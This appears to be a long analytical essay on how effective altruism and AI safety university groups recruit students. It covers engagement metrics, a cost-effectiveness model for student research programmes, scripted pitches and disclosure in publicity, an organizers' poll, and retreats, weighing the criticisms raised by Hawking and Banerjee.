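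CEA's leaders had thought about this danger before Hawking wrote. In the comments on its 2021 update, CEA said it wanted growth of about 40% and not much more, because people learn to question their own beliefs and explain their reasoning by working alongside experienced colleagues, perhaps for a couple of years. With faster growth, it said, there would be too few experienced colleagues to learn from. If nobody left, 40% annual growth would mean that about 29% of highly engaged EAs had reached that level within the past year, compared with 50% if the number doubled each year. CEA's explanation supports Hawking's guess that the leaders had a subtler aim than the headline number, but it doesn't show how much of that aim reached the campuses.

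One commenter on Hawking's essay had talked to organizers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Penn and Columbia, and found them usually "extremely aware" of the difference between commitment and competence. They tended to say they were looking for people who did good research, took useful jobs or started projects. The commenter admitted that the organizers might talk differently to other people. The organizers also came from some of the most selective and best-supported universities, while Hawking was most worried about newer groups with less experience.

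The founder of Yale's EA group made a similar defence of the movement's leaders. He said that in the discussions he had seen of more than 100 candidates for jobs and funding, how a person thought mattered far more than how committed they were. But he agreed that commitment is easier to measure and so easier to over-optimize. When another commenter suggested that the standard was lower for people hired to build groups, he accepted that this could be true, since a campus may have only one or two plausible candidates, who are likely to be sociable and enthusiastic.

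### Are sceptics more likely to leave?

Hawking's whole argument depends on the claim that EA groups disproportionately lost thoughtful people, and the evidence for it is thin. He and several friends found the groups off-putting, which shows that the groups lost some thoughtful people, but he would also have needed to know how many credulous or indifferent students left.

Only some of Hawking's own examples describe careful critics. A friend at another university closely resembled Alice: he raised objections when a fellowship facilitator invited them and never got a satisfactory reply. But another friend, a mathematician who called EA a cult, had not been to any EA events as far as Hawking knew. Hawking stayed away after some people confidently told him that the organization wanted to trick him into signing away his future income. Students like the last two are reacting to a group's reputation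 before examining its arguments. A group should still care about losing them, but their cases don't show that close scrutiny leads people to leave.

A longtime organizer in Cambridge, England, reported that volunteers near the EA table at a freshers' fair overheard about ten groups of three students call EA a cult after visiting it. That was 1% to 1.5% of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who came through, and the true share was presumably higher because the volunteers can't have heard everyone. A sceptical commenter replied that he wouldn't change much because of a few 18-year-olds' casual impressions, and preferred to hear from people who had thought about EA and then rejected it. The organizer answered that many of these students would become influential, and that even those who didn't make such remarks would hear them. Neither could say whether the students who called EA a cult were more thoughtful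 than the ones who signed up.

A group could find out with modest effort whether its strongest critics are more likely to drop out. Before the first session, it could ask fellows how convinced they are and what their best objection is. Someone outside the group could grade the quality of the objections without knowing who wrote them. At the end of term, the organizers could compare the dropout rate of the strongest critics with that of the other fellows. Hawking suggested offering pizza to fellows who drop out in exchange for feedback, and they would probably be more candid with an outsider.

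Results can change a lot depending on what is assumed about former participants who don't answer the survey. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which covers a research programme rather than a campus group, gives a preferred estimate that 7.9% of participants became AI safety researchers because of the programme. The figure falls to 4 out of 249, or 1.6%, if none of the people who ignored the survey became researchers because of it. People who disliked a programme may be especially likely to ignore its surveys.

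None of this would cover students who heard a rumour and never applied, so a funder would need to survey the campus to learn about them. In the comments on CEA's 2021 update, a reader proposed choosing at random which of the shortlisted universities received paid organizers. Researchers could then survey a sample of all students at both sets of universities about EA, and learn whether well-funded recruitment made the wider student body more or less sympathetic to it.

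### Recording conversations

Hawking objected to contact databases partly because they were kept secret. Some committee members of EA groups had recorded the details of their conversations with students without asking, and were surprised to learn that anyone minded. A student who thinks they are having a friendly chat about careers may feel deceived on finding out that the other person made notes on it afterwards. As a rule of thumb, Hawking proposed that organizers avoid any practice that many people would find creepy if they knew about it. Because organizers can lose their sense of what seems creepy, he advised them to ask a few friends outside EA first.

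A commenter who mentored organizers at the University of Texas thought a database was fine if the group was open about it. In her version, an organizer asks which causes and opportunities interest the student, explains that the group will use the answers to pass on suitable jobs and events, and promises to delete the answers on request.

This deals with the secrecy only if the explanation is complete. What the organizer said covers a note that a student wants to hear about summer internships, but not a note that the student seems persuadable or should meet a particular committed member at the next dinner. A right to deletion is also of little use to someone who can't see the entry. A better test of openness would be whether the organizer would be comfortable showing the student the whole record.

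Deletion also creates a small measurement problem. Students who ask a group to erase their details probably include many whom it has put off, so the group loses one of its few signs that something went wrong. It could keep an anonymous tally of deletion requests. It is unknown how many EA groups kept such databases, or how many told students about them. The practice could be just as useful to an AI safety club, and Hawking's objection would apply equally.

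### Turning students into research years

A headcount counts every committed person equally, while a more ambitious approach estimates the value of their future work. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (July 2023) presents a model that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, used to compare four kinds of student programme. One was a "Student Group", an invented composite resembling the AI safety clubs at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. This composite was not an EA group, and the model covers only technical research.

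The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). For each participant, the model multiplies several factors and adds up the result over 60 years:

QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · k(t) dt

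Here *s* expresses the person's likely jobs in research-scientist equivalents, so that a professor counts as ten research scientists and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. Ability is *a*. Inside the integral, *h* is the share of a full-time year spent on research, *r* the relevance of the topic, *p* productivity compared with the person's peak, *d* a discount for work done later, and *k* the chance that the person is still in AI. The benefit is the difference between the results with and without the programme.

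In a simplified example, ten undergraduates take part in a programme that costs $200,000. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work for 58 years. The programme leads them to choose adversarial robustness instead of topics with no relevance to safety. Each student contributes an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per million dollars.

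That example leaves out the discount. In the full model, research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, because an early contributor can do more to shape a small, growing field. A year of work done ten years from now is therefore worth about 11% as much as a year of work done today. With this discount, the ten undergraduates' 58-year careers would count as less than three years each, and the result would drop from 58 QARYs per million dollars to about 3.

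The estimate for the composite club, which had a budget of $350,000, swung similarly. It started at 180 QARYs and fell to 170 when the model included the odds of becoming a researcher. Adjusting for ability and the relevance of research topics raised it to 980. Adjusting for productivity, departures from the field and the discount lowered it to 50, or about 140 per million dollars. The comparable figures were 170 for paying a very productive scientist to spend a year on a relevant topic and 340 for undergraduate research stipends.

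The results depend most on which research is considered relevant and on the discount. Different but plausible views about relevance could change the results by a factor of 1,000. The discount has a large effect on every programme's total and also changes the club's ranking. The club comes first of the four programmes with a very high discount and joint last with a very low one, because it includes PhD students, who will produce research soon. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has good reason to choose a high discount, which raises the estimated value of clubs that teach people to expect this.

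The paper describes most of the model's inputs as second-hand guesses, made after "a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency and for differences of opinion between CAIS staff and outside practitioners. The model was meant to support decisions rather than determine them. Its explicit assumptions are an improvement on an unexplained headcount because a reader who disagrees with a number can change it and see how the result changes.

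The model doesn't solve Hawking's problem, however, because it multiplies the value per participant by the number of participants and so leaves out students who were put off before joining. It could in principle show a loss for a participant who would have gone into safety research if not for a bad experience, if anyone had an estimate of how often that happens. A student who hears the arguments, thinks hard and decides that other research matters more adds nothing to the score. That is reasonable for a funder that wants more safety research, but it omits much of the purpose of a discussion course that promises to help students think for themselves.

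### What CEA and Kairos measure now

CEA deliberately put growth aside in 2024. Its strategy for 2025 and 2026, *Stewardship*, returned to growth, but not "at all costs". A commenter on *sofiiaf's quick takes*, an EA Forum thread, thought people used the term "HEA" less than they had a few years earlier, but the idea is still in use. In October 2024, CEA set targets for ten university EA groups, including those at Harvard, Oxford and Columbia (Banerjee's old group). By the 2026–27 academic year, each group should be producing at least eight new highly engaged people a year who take significant action, along with at least 50 completed fellowships and 15 to 20 members at EA conferences.

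CEA asked organizers in a footnote not to "naively optimize" for these goals. In another, it acknowledged past problems with overzealous organizers but said the groups were now far from that. It also wanted at least two of the ten to become models of good reasoning as well as of community building. CEA gave no numerical measure of good reasoning, so an organizer with limited time can still judge the group's success at recruitment much more easily than its success at reasoning.

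A test can measure whether students understood the ideas, whether or not they agree with them, but it can't measure whether they felt free to reject them. CEA gave participants ten multiple-choice questions at the end of its 2021 online introductory course, and 40% to 50% of participants got at least nine right.

*CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reported that 25% more people engaged with CEA's programmes in 2025 than the year before. That figure covers conferences and online services as well as groups, and it measures participation rather than its effects. In the discussion of the results, a new CEA staff member said that measuring effects such as career changes and donations was a top priority, but that he was still learning and had no method to share yet. CEA had made its newsletter count harder to inflate by tracking the subscribers who actively engage with it,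 because many of the others never open it.

Kairos publicizes how many groups and organizers it works with. Those figures measure the size of its network, not what students get from it, though Kairos may well track more than it publicizes. Its funder, Coefficient Giving, has relied on the 2023 career survey, which missed people who had left.

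## Scripted pitches and reading lists that lead to one conclusion

Hawking and Banerjee both thought that EA organizers' eagerness for committed members affected what they told newcomers. Hawking objected to scripted introductions, and Banerjee to a fellowship whose weekly topics led up to AI safety. At AI safety clubs, by contrast, students knew that the course was about AI, but organizers didn't always mention in their publicity that they were worried about human extinction.

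### Four practices that are easy to confuse

An organizer writes or learns a prepared explanation in advance so that newcomers get an accurate account. Teachers use lesson notes for the same reason, and a nervous second-year student at a stall will probably describe a course better with notes. A sign-up script can sound identical, but its writer chose the wording to bring as many people as possible to the next event. A cumulative syllabus is written on the assumption that fellows accepted the previous week's material. A pitch with a hidden purpose leaves out something the organizer knows would affect a student's decision to join.

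When judging any of these, it helps to ask whether students know the group's aim, get answers to their objections, and are still welcome after disagreeing. The cases in this table are invented.

| Practice | A version that passes | A version that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared explanation | The organizer reads out what all eight weeks cover, then puts the page away and takes questions | The organizer answers a question by reading the same paragraph again |
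| Sign-up script | The group tries two posters and keeps the one that students understand better | The group drops the line about AI because fewer people sign up after reading it |
| Cumulative syllabus | A fellow who rejects longtermism in week five spends week six on what AI could do to people alive today | The facilitator thanks the fellow and carries on as if everyone had agreed |
| Hidden purpose | None, though a short pitch can leave AI out if the sign-up page names it | An organizer who cares mainly about AI tells students that the course is about choosing charities |

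### What Hawking reported

Hawking had come across EA organizers who introduced newcomers to the movement by reading from a script. One of his friends said he would "run far" from almost any group that tried to recruit him with a speech someone else had written, even if its beliefs seemed harmless. Hawking was struck that many organizers saw nothing odd in this. They didn't realize that listeners might trust a speech less if they knew its author had designed it to convert as many of them as possible.

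He didn't name the groups or reproduce a script, so readers can't tell whether these organizers were using sign-up scripts or ordinary prepared explanations. His friend was also reacting to an imagined case. But whatever a script's author intended, an organizer who reads it out may not be able to defend it. CEA knew that some organizers were in this position. Commenting on Banerjee's essay, *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), the head of CEA's university groups team wrote that roughly the most common reason for declining to support a group was that its organizers agreed with EA ideas without understanding the arguments around them. CEA tested their understanding by raising counterarguments in interviews. It still accepted some organizers who didn't understand important arguments, because it expected students to still be learning.

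Hawking's second piece of evidence is the friend whose objections in an EA fellowship never got a satisfying reply. In the first session, the organizers set out the foundational arguments and invited criticism. They were grateful for his, but then built on the claims he doubted without returning to his objections. He later used "too EA" to describe something that seems to give you a choice while pushing you in one direction.

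This is a second-hand account of one fellow's experience, and he judged what counted as a satisfying reply. A facilitator might also thank someone and move on for innocent reasons, such as not knowing the answer or trying to be polite. One former university organizer recalled wanting people to be able to share a view without feeling obliged to defend it, while not wanting to endorse every view by staying silent. But these reasons only explain the first session. Before the next one, the facilitator could have looked for an answer or admitted that the group didn't have one.

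The third piece of evidence is an organizer's remark to Hawking that they would "kind of want to" play any series of moves that would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, or get the student into another important-seeming job. This was one person's wish, and there is no sign that they acted on it. Plenty of people who believe a catastrophe is coming would probably feel the same temptation. The remark is troubling because such moves would work equally well if the organizer were wrong about AI.

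### Explaining and persuading

Hawking thought that many organizers saw their main job as persuading people of certain truths and coaxing them into certain careers. He wanted them to give students useful tools and important questions, then help them work out their own answers.

An explanation succeeds when a student can state the argument and say where it is weakest, even if they reject it, while persuasion succeeds when the student agrees. Persuasion isn't inherently dishonest, and lecturers do it whenever they defend a theory. An organizer who says "I think AI could kill us, here is why, and please tell me where I've gone wrong" is trying to persuade, but the student can still examine the reasons and reject them. Persuasion becomes a problem when organizers choose what to say by whether it produces agreement, regardless of whether it gives the student a good reason to agree.

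The AI safety clubs at Harvard and MIT tested readings in a way that could serve either teaching or persuasion. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, they sometimes gave different readings to different discussion groups. They also watched how the groups that met early in the week responded, and if those fellows weren't getting much out of a text, they looked for a clearer one before the other groups met. Marketers compare advertisements in much the same way. The clubs wanted readings that taught fellows more and kept them engaged. If they had instead kept whichever reading left the most fellows worried about AI, the same experiment would have tested persuasion.

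Some EA organizers apparently chose their words for the effect on attendance. A critic of EA groups had heard organizers say that a first conversation should be optimized to get the newcomer to another event. These organizers advised against disagreeing directly or being too intense, and suggested talking about interests the newcomer shared with EA. They thought any harm to people's reasoning would be temporary, because newcomers would start to care about good thinking once they were excited about doing good. The critic had seen no evidence for this beyond the intuitions of fairly new organizers.

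An organizer with two years' experience of university groups replied that they left animal welfare out of first conversations about EA because it reliably put off more people than any other topic. Leaving it out clearly brought more people in, and the organizer wanted systematic evidence of harm before giving that up, such as a comparison showing that recruits of groups like theirs were less critical than similar students. Neither side had any such evidence. But the organizer was asking only whether the practice made the movement's reasoning worse, and a student might want to know in advance that the group takes farmed animals seriously, regardless of how the omission affects the average recruit. The omission was fairly mild, because the standard EA course covers animal welfare in its third week.

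### The Arete fellowship, week by week

Banerjee described Columbia's Arete fellowship as a series of excited announcements. In this account, fellows are told in the first week that they have an immense opportunity to do good, and in the second that some charities are far better than others. In the third, they are told to empathize with animals. The fourth week's message is that the world might end, and that they should take this more seriously than everything before it. In the fifth, they are told to care about future beings, and to take ideas more seriously if they find this weird. In the sixth, they are told that AI is going to kill everyone, and the facilitator says they should work on it, having heard this from 80,000 Hours. The seventh week is for the fellows' own opinions, but the facilitator responds to any criticism of EA by lecturing for several minutes. In the eighth, fellows are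 told it is time to go to a conference, a retreat or the San Francisco Bay Area.

He wrote that he was "obviously exaggerating", but he thought the sketch was close to how EA fellowships worked, especially under an excited new organizer. He also acknowledged that facilitators were sometimes right to defend EA.

Banerjee identified the fellowship's syllabus as the EA handbook, the standard curriculum that CEA publishes and that groups can adapt. Its topics and their order broadly match his sketch, but its tone is different. At Williams College, *Introductory Fellowship* recommends a "scout mindset" in the first week, the habit of trying to see what is true instead of defending a side. It presents the third week's topic, animal suffering, as a question, and titles the fourth week "Our final century?" EA Bristol's *Week 7 What do you think* also makes room for fellows' own opinions. The compilers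 of the standard course admit in its introduction that other people would have drawn up a different curriculum, and they encourage students to ask what evidence would convince them that they were wrong.

A CEA staff member who worked on the online version of the course replied to the criticism by listing some of the handbook's existing material. The third week covered "Cause X", an important problem that the movement might not have recognized yet, and the seventh included a long list of other candidate causes. But the staff member guessed that much of the trouble came from how people treated one another, which better readings wouldn't fix. That is consistent with Banerjee's sketch, where the pressure comes mostly from what the facilitator says. One of the facilitator's lines does have a counterpart in the written course's introduction, where a section called "Taking ideas seriously" invites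 students to ask what an idea would mean for their lives and careers if it were true.

The time the course gives each topic also matters. A new EA organizer counted three weeks on longtermism and existential risk in CEA's syllabus and thought that was too much for an introduction. The organizer had come to EA as a vegan campaigner, and their own first fellowship spent only one of its six weeks on longtermism. They were later convinced anyway, and thought other newcomers might also need time to digest such unfamiliar ideas.

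The order of the topics is harder to judge. Any good course builds on earlier material, and nobody accuses a chemistry lecturer of manipulation for teaching atoms before molecules. The difference is that a fellow can reasonably reject almost any step on the way from charity to AI. To arrive at AI safety by the route the syllabus takes, a fellow might have to accept these five claims:

1. People should compare problems by how much good they could do.
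2. Everyone's interests count equally, however distant they are.
3. Future people count too.
4. Humanity could go extinct fairly soon.
5. AI is the likeliest cause, and more people working on it would help.

Suppose a fellowship covers five claims, one per week, and a fellow is 80% confident in the first claim and 80% confident in each later claim if the earlier ones are true. Their confidence that all five are true should then be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the facilitator treats each claim as settled once its week is over, the fellow may end up far more confident than that, even if no session included a bad argument.

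However, someone who thinks AI could kill people who are alive today has a reason to work on AI safety without accepting longtermism. A facilitator who points this out to a fellow who rejected week five's argument is answering the objection. Hawking's friend instead described carrying on as though the fellow had agreed.

The choice of readings can also narrow the discussion. A commenter on Banerjee's essay found an EA group's AI safety reading list very helpful but saw no substantive criticism in it. The commenter said that references to criticism of longtermism usually came from people who agreed with longtermism and were listing counterarguments to be thorough. Yale's EA fellowship had a similar weakness, since the reading for its session on critiques of EA was by an effective altruist. Such writers can be fair, but they have already decided that the objections fail.

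CEA advised organizers against the behaviour Banerjee described. Another commenter pointed out that the facilitator guides they had read contained quite clear instructions to guide the conversation without giving too many opinions or trying to convince anyone. *Potential Pitfalls in University EA Community Building*, based on a 2023 conference talk, warned groups against being overly zealous. It is unclear how many facilitators ignored official guidance by lecturing their fellows, since Banerjee had direct experience of only one group.

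### Banerjee's five fellows

In the last week of an Arete fellowship he facilitated, Banerjee asked his fellows what they thought was the world's most pressing problem. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety. The two who chose AI safety had never studied AI, and he suspected that poor reasoning had played a large part in their answers. He spent his time pushing them to apply for EA conferences, workshops on existential risk and Columbia EA's advanced fellowships, instead of telling them about his suspicion or helping them think it through. He did not follow up with the other three.

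One commenter rightly replied that two out of five was weak evidence of groupthink. If the five had been a random sample of fellows, the result would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 5% and 85%. Banerjee didn't mention asking the same question in the first week, so the two may have arrived with their views. That would fit his own doubts about facilitators' influence, since he thought that people who become highly engaged tend to have had a similar worldview already.

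Another commenter disagreed that a person needs a background in AI to prioritise it, since nobody expects students to study climate science before deciding that climate change is the most important problem. Banerjee had partly anticipated this objection, saying that any unusual cause would be a shaky choice after Arete, whereas a mainstream one starts with more in its favour. The commenter replied that this meant deferring to wider society, which hasn't chosen its causes by a very reliable process.

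Banerjee has a point, because a student who worries about climate change can rely on a large body of expert opinion independent of the facilitator, while a student who first heard about AI risk in week six may have little to rely on besides the facilitator. But a background in AI is a poor test of whether someone has thought the question through. The commenter who dismissed the two-in-five figure suggested a better test, which was whether fellows could give their reasons in their own words or only repeated phrases they had heard. A facilitator could use that test on all five fellows, including the one who chose climate change.

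Banerjee's account of what he did next is stronger evidence than the fellows' answers, because he was describing his own behaviour and regretted it. The invitations led to the group's most exciting opportunities. He didn't exclude the three fellows who disagreed with him, but he encouraged only the two who agreed with him to pursue those opportunities. The two also lost out, because nobody examined their reasoning. Banerjee later wished that experienced members would more often ask newcomers why they took AI safety seriously. He thought one reason they didn't was that asking might change the newcomer's mind.

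### What fits into a club-fair pitch

A critic who knew several people in EA community building accused them more directly of hiding their purpose. The critic said they believed AI was a very serious threat to humanity's survival but thought this was too weird to tell new members. They introduced global health and animal welfare first, and when they got to AI, they began with its misuse by people in order to build trust. The critic would not have objected if this order had reflected what they believed, but said that in a couple of cases it was a deliberate way to warm people up. The critic named no groups, and a couple of cases could be rare exceptions.

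An EA organizer who had run stalls at club fairs defended gradual introductions. Many students at a fair want only a sentence or two of explanation. If the organizer says that EA looks for the most effective careers and charities, people assume it is about global poverty. Mentioning AI first misrepresents the many members who care more about other problems. The organizer also thought that most people need to hear an unfamiliar idea several times before they take it seriously. The organizer didn't accept that choosing words carefully was a "persuasion game", and pointed out that politicians and public health officials do it too. The organizer said that "I believe there's a decent chance AI could kill us all" and "I believe that we aren't taking the risks of AI seriously enough" communicate similar ideas, but people hear them quite differently.

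Most of this is reasonable. Clear communication isn't manipulation, and nobody can summarize eight weeks of reading at a stall. But the two example sentences differ more in meaning than the organizer suggested. Someone who worries only about biased hiring software could say the second one, so a student who hears it learns very little about what the speaker fears.

The critic's answer was to speak personally and say what they liked about EA, what they believed, and where other members disagreed. An organizer could say, "We compare ways of doing good. I worry most about AI, but plenty of people here care more about global health." That takes less than ten seconds and is fair to both the organizer and the group.

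*Introductory Program*, CEA's page for the course, lists five questions that students will explore. They mention pandemics, climate change and careers, but not AI. The page also describes the curriculum week by week, so careful readers can learn more than the list covers. The form that Columbia EA used in autumn 2025, two years after Banerjee's essay, opens with careers, cause prioritization and cost-effectiveness. These are honest descriptions of a general EA course, but they are incomplete if the organizers see AI as the focus they hope fellows will adopt, rather than as one topic among several.

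### How AI safety groups described themselves

The organizer who listed the student groups with AI safety activities in 2022 also wrote a guide to starting EA groups and AI safety clubs. In publicity, the organizer would probably have avoided the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" to "appear more mainstream". The guide also warned that it is easy to make AI safety sound absurd, and that hype about AGI could lead some students to work on making AI more powerful.

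The guide's main example was the EA group at Georgia Tech, which ran the AGI Safety Fundamentals course for 33 people in spring 2022. The group's publicity highlighted current research in deep learning and interpretability, in the context of making AI safe and beneficial. About 30 of the participants had not been involved with the group before, and about 15 planned to work in AI safety by the time the organizer wrote. The group also offered a free copy of *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, to anyone who filled in a one-minute form. The group was almost certainly not trying to hide the subject, since the book is about the danger of losing control of AI.

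The advice still partly fails the first question, because it tells organizers to leave out a concern that motivates many of them because of how it would make them look. This matters less the sooner students find out. The AGI course covered existential risk in its early weeks, so a student who felt misled could leave after a few meetings. In an EA fellowship that reaches AI in week six, a student would by then have spent more than a month making friends and getting used to the group's way of thinking.

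The Harvard and MIT clubs adjusted what they emphasized rather than avoiding particular words. In autumn 2022, they presented their courses mainly as a way to explore unusual technical problems that "also happen to be extremely important". They tailored their emails to different audiences and left the wider implications of advanced AI mostly to the courses and social events. The organizers did find the technical problems exciting and told students the subject was important, so this was closer to emphasis than concealment. A student who joined for the mathematics might still have been surprised by how worried the organizers were.

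That kind of surprise seems to have happened at the University of Buenos Aires. A founder of its AI safety group wrote that they put little emphasis on catastrophic risks at first and presented the course as an exploration of AI's risks and effects on society. The readings introduced the heavier topics gradually. A physics professor who attended regularly had come to learn about reducing bias in her research and found the subject much bigger than she expected. The founder described this as a pleasant surprise, and it may have been, since the professor kept coming. The account doesn't include the views of anyone who felt misled and left.

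### The 2024 organizers' poll

*AI Safety University Organizing* (2024), which collects opinions from organizers of 13 groups, is the best evidence of what AI safety organizers thought about disclosure. It began in June with an online meeting of 13 current and prospective organizers from nine universities. Over the next two months, its compilers asked organizers at 11 universities for a document of about two pages on how their group worked, and received seven. They turned the main points into 21 claims, which they put to about 15 organizers in August at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for people who run AI safety groups. The organizers voted for or against each claim and, separately, on whether to discuss it. They then discussed the eight that the most people wanted to discuss.

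Two of the claims were about honesty in publicity:

| Claim | For | Against | Wanted to discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic concerns | 9 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, "including being ~doomy" | 3.5 | 8 | 8 |

The compilers didn't explain the half votes, which may have come from undecided voters. The totals show that several of those present didn't vote on one or both claims.

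The first result is nearly the opposite of the 2022 guide's advice, and the compilers marked it "very confident". One possible reason is that the idea of dangerous AI had become much more familiar, so naming it did a club less harm. But the guide was one person's view, so the two sources don't show that organizers in general had changed their minds. Organizers also agreed less closely than the vote suggests, because they saw "a lot of latitude" in the wording. Their examples ranged from "existential risks" to "risks from advanced AI". A poster with the second phrase might satisfy some organizers' reading of the claim while giving students little more information than the Georgia Tech publicity had.

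The second result probably doesn't show that most voters opposed being as truthful as possible with students, because the claim combined two questions. Someone could vote against it because they were willing to mislead students or because they disliked a gloomy tone. An organizer who thought catastrophe was unlikely would have been dishonest to sound doomy. Others may have thought that a poster should be accurate but need not include everything its author believes. The claim was one of the most popular choices for discussion, so the organizers almost certainly talked about it, but the written takeaways have no separate entry on it. The remark about latitude may have come from that conversation.

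The two results are compatible. If 15 people were present, at least two must have voted for naming catastrophic risk and against being as truthful as possible, and the real overlap was probably larger. They may have thought that publicity should name the danger without dwelling on it. It would have been clearer to ask separately whether it is acceptable for outreach to leave a false impression, and whether organizers should tell newcomers how likely they think a catastrophe is.

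Organizers in the same poll split almost evenly, 6.5 to 6, on whether clubs should avoid changing BlueDot's standard syllabus too much, so not all of them were attached to a fixed reading list. They were a small group who had chosen to attend a workshop on running AI safety clubs, and the poll didn't ask students whether a club's publicity had given them an accurate impression.

Vagueness can cause problems for organizers too. Lucy and Josh defined AI safety so broadly that the members who worried about extinction were outnumbered, and they later advised future organizers to "communicate precisely".

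## Retreats and the pressure to agree

A student who attends every session of an eight-week EA fellowship may spend only eight hours in discussion, and a retreat can fit in more than that on its first full day. Supporters and critics agree that retreats change people's plans more readily than weekly meetings do, but they dispute whether this is because students finally have time to think or because they find it harder to disagree.

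### Who goes and what they do

Farestvedt (2024) studied 15 EA retreats for *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats* while interning at CEA, which had helped pay for them. The university retreats had a median of 15 attendees and ranged from 7 to 45. Most were open to anyone active in the group, though some organizers picked from a list of applicants. CEA's median contribution to a university retreat was $2,061, or very roughly $140 a head. Venues took up about 60% of the budget and ranged from campground bungalows to expensive resorts. Six of the 15 retreats charged attendees a fee, averaging about $45.

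Harvard's EA group held a fairly typical retreat in spring 2022, with about 32 attendees. They arrived on Friday evening and played board games. On Saturday they went hiking, then chose between one-on-one walks and workshops on AI policy or forecasting. In the evening they held "Hamming circles", in which a small group helps each member with a major problem, and sat around a fire pit or in a hot tub. Sunday included more walks, a session on careers and a closing session.

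Newcomers are often outnumbered, or nearly so. The organizers of an EA retreat in the American Midwest took advice from more experienced people and aimed for an even split between applicants and already highly engaged members. Another EA organizer ran a four-day retreat in place of the fellowship, with eight fellows, four facilitators and, for one day, four visiting professionals.

Attendees usually leave with something to do next. Farestvedt recommends "actionable next steps", such as a session in which everyone applies for a career advice call with 80,000 Hours. Seven of 16 attendees at retreats in New Zealand and the Midwest applied for one as a result. Other attendees made plans to go to an EA conference together or to start a group. The Midwest retreat led to one new AI safety group.

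### The case for retreats

In April 2022, an organizer of the Harvard retreat argued on the EA Forum that retreats should be a top priority for university groups, perhaps the top one. At EA conferences, the organizer had repeatedly heard about people who accepted the case for EA's causes but kept their existing plans until a retreat made them feel they ought to change their lives.

The organizer explained that a fellowship feels like a class, where students are used to discussing ideas without acting on them. Ambitious students also tend to choose careers that fit their self-image, so a change of plan can feel like a change of identity. On this view, they need a couple of days away from their routine, among people who have already made such a change. The organizer recommended at least one night away, preferably two, with newcomers making up less than half the group.

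When a commenter asked how many attendees changed their plans, the organizer guessed, without much confidence, that 5% to 10% made a major shift, which would be two or three people at the Harvard retreat. The organizer's example was someone who arrives thinking that EA is a good way to approach climate policy and leaves deeply worried about existential risk. The commenter had made many connections at such events but had not become much more motivated or ambitious, and wondered if walks around campus would provide most of the benefit. The organizer thought not, because walks lack "sustained interaction in a self-contained social world".

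The organizer's stories, like the answers to the 2023 career survey, came from people who had stayed involved.

A more modest case for retreats is that they help people make friends. Attendees most often told Farestvedt about the deeper connections they had formed. She reasoned that people who feel at home in a group stay longer and so have more chances to do something useful. *Uses of EA retreats*, about a December 2021 retreat for people who ran university EA groups in the UK, reports that attendees who knew nobody beforehand benefited most. One attendee found a co-founder for a journal, and two others had since studied together more than ten times.

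In autumn 2022, the April post's author helped organize two retreats for the AI safety clubs at Harvard and MIT. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, 85 different people attended. They included many of the keenest fellows from the clubs' introductory course, their facilitators and research mentors, and guests from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Open Philanthropy. The organizers thought the retreats were unusually effective because "multiple participants" at each said they had become significantly more likely to pursue a career in AI safety or a related field.

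The organizers didn't say how many people "multiple" meant, and they wrote in the same term, too early to know what anyone went on to do. A member of CEA's events team, who follows up on EA conferences a few months later, has found that people act on many of the intentions they report at the end, but not all. The clubs had also invited many of their most engaged fellows, and the presence of possible employers and a funder may have encouraged them to sound committed.

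In August 2023, the April post's author withdrew their endorsement of it, partly because they thought Banerjee was right about the role of retreats in EA groups' problems. They had also underestimated how costly retreats were. They now preferred events with a specific audience and purpose, such as a visit to Washington for students interested in AI policy who had never spent time there, but still thought university groups should consider running retreats.

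### Banerjee's two retreats

Banerjee took Columbia's EA fellowship in the spring of his first year. When it ended, he asked the organizers how to get more involved, and they told him about an EA Global conference in San Francisco and a retreat for longtermist community builders. He went to both, three months after first getting involved.

He had about thirty one-on-one conversations at the conference and felt welcome there. At the retreat he felt lost. People talked about strange ideas he knew nothing about, and he mostly nodded or said "that makes sense". After each conversation he told himself not to change his beliefs too much. But almost everyone he met said that AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home a longtermist who prioritized AI safety.

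He changed his mind only after several months and after rereading some of the movement's critics. In the meantime, his new views won him approval at EA events. When he later said he might not be a longtermist, people expected him to justify himself, but nobody had asked him to justify prioritizing AI safety.

The retreat was for people who build EA groups, so its attendees were probably more committed than those at an ordinary campus retreat. Banerjee also admitted that his essay was more aggressive in tone than he intended, which he attributed to feeling disillusioned and betrayed.

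He later hosted a retreat for students from Columbia, Cornell, NYU and the University of Pennsylvania, who were taking or had just finished an EA fellowship. He felt he had to run it because "that's what all good community builders do". He thought the students got on well, but he had not convinced any of them to take EA seriously and felt he had failed. He knew convincing them wasn't necessarily the goal, but he had been aiming for it anyway.

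This second retreat shows that a weekend away doesn't automatically convert people. It also lacked the large group of committed members that the April 2022 post recommended. Retreats may persuade people mainly when most of those present already agree, but we can't tell from two events with such different audiences.

### Why it might be harder to disagree

Banerjee argued that retreats disable people's "epistemic immune system", the ordinary caution that stops them from believing a strange claim before checking it. He accepted that the claims might be true but objected to how people came to believe them.

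Banerjee argued that a newcomer in an unfamiliar place, surrounded by people who seem to know one another, may not want to draw attention by contradicting the organizers, because it is easier to hide a disagreement and fit in. He also thought it was a bad sign if people feared losing friends when they stopped seeming "impactful". After arguing with a facilitator at a retreat, a student may have to share meals with them for two more days, whereas on campus the student could go home after an hour.

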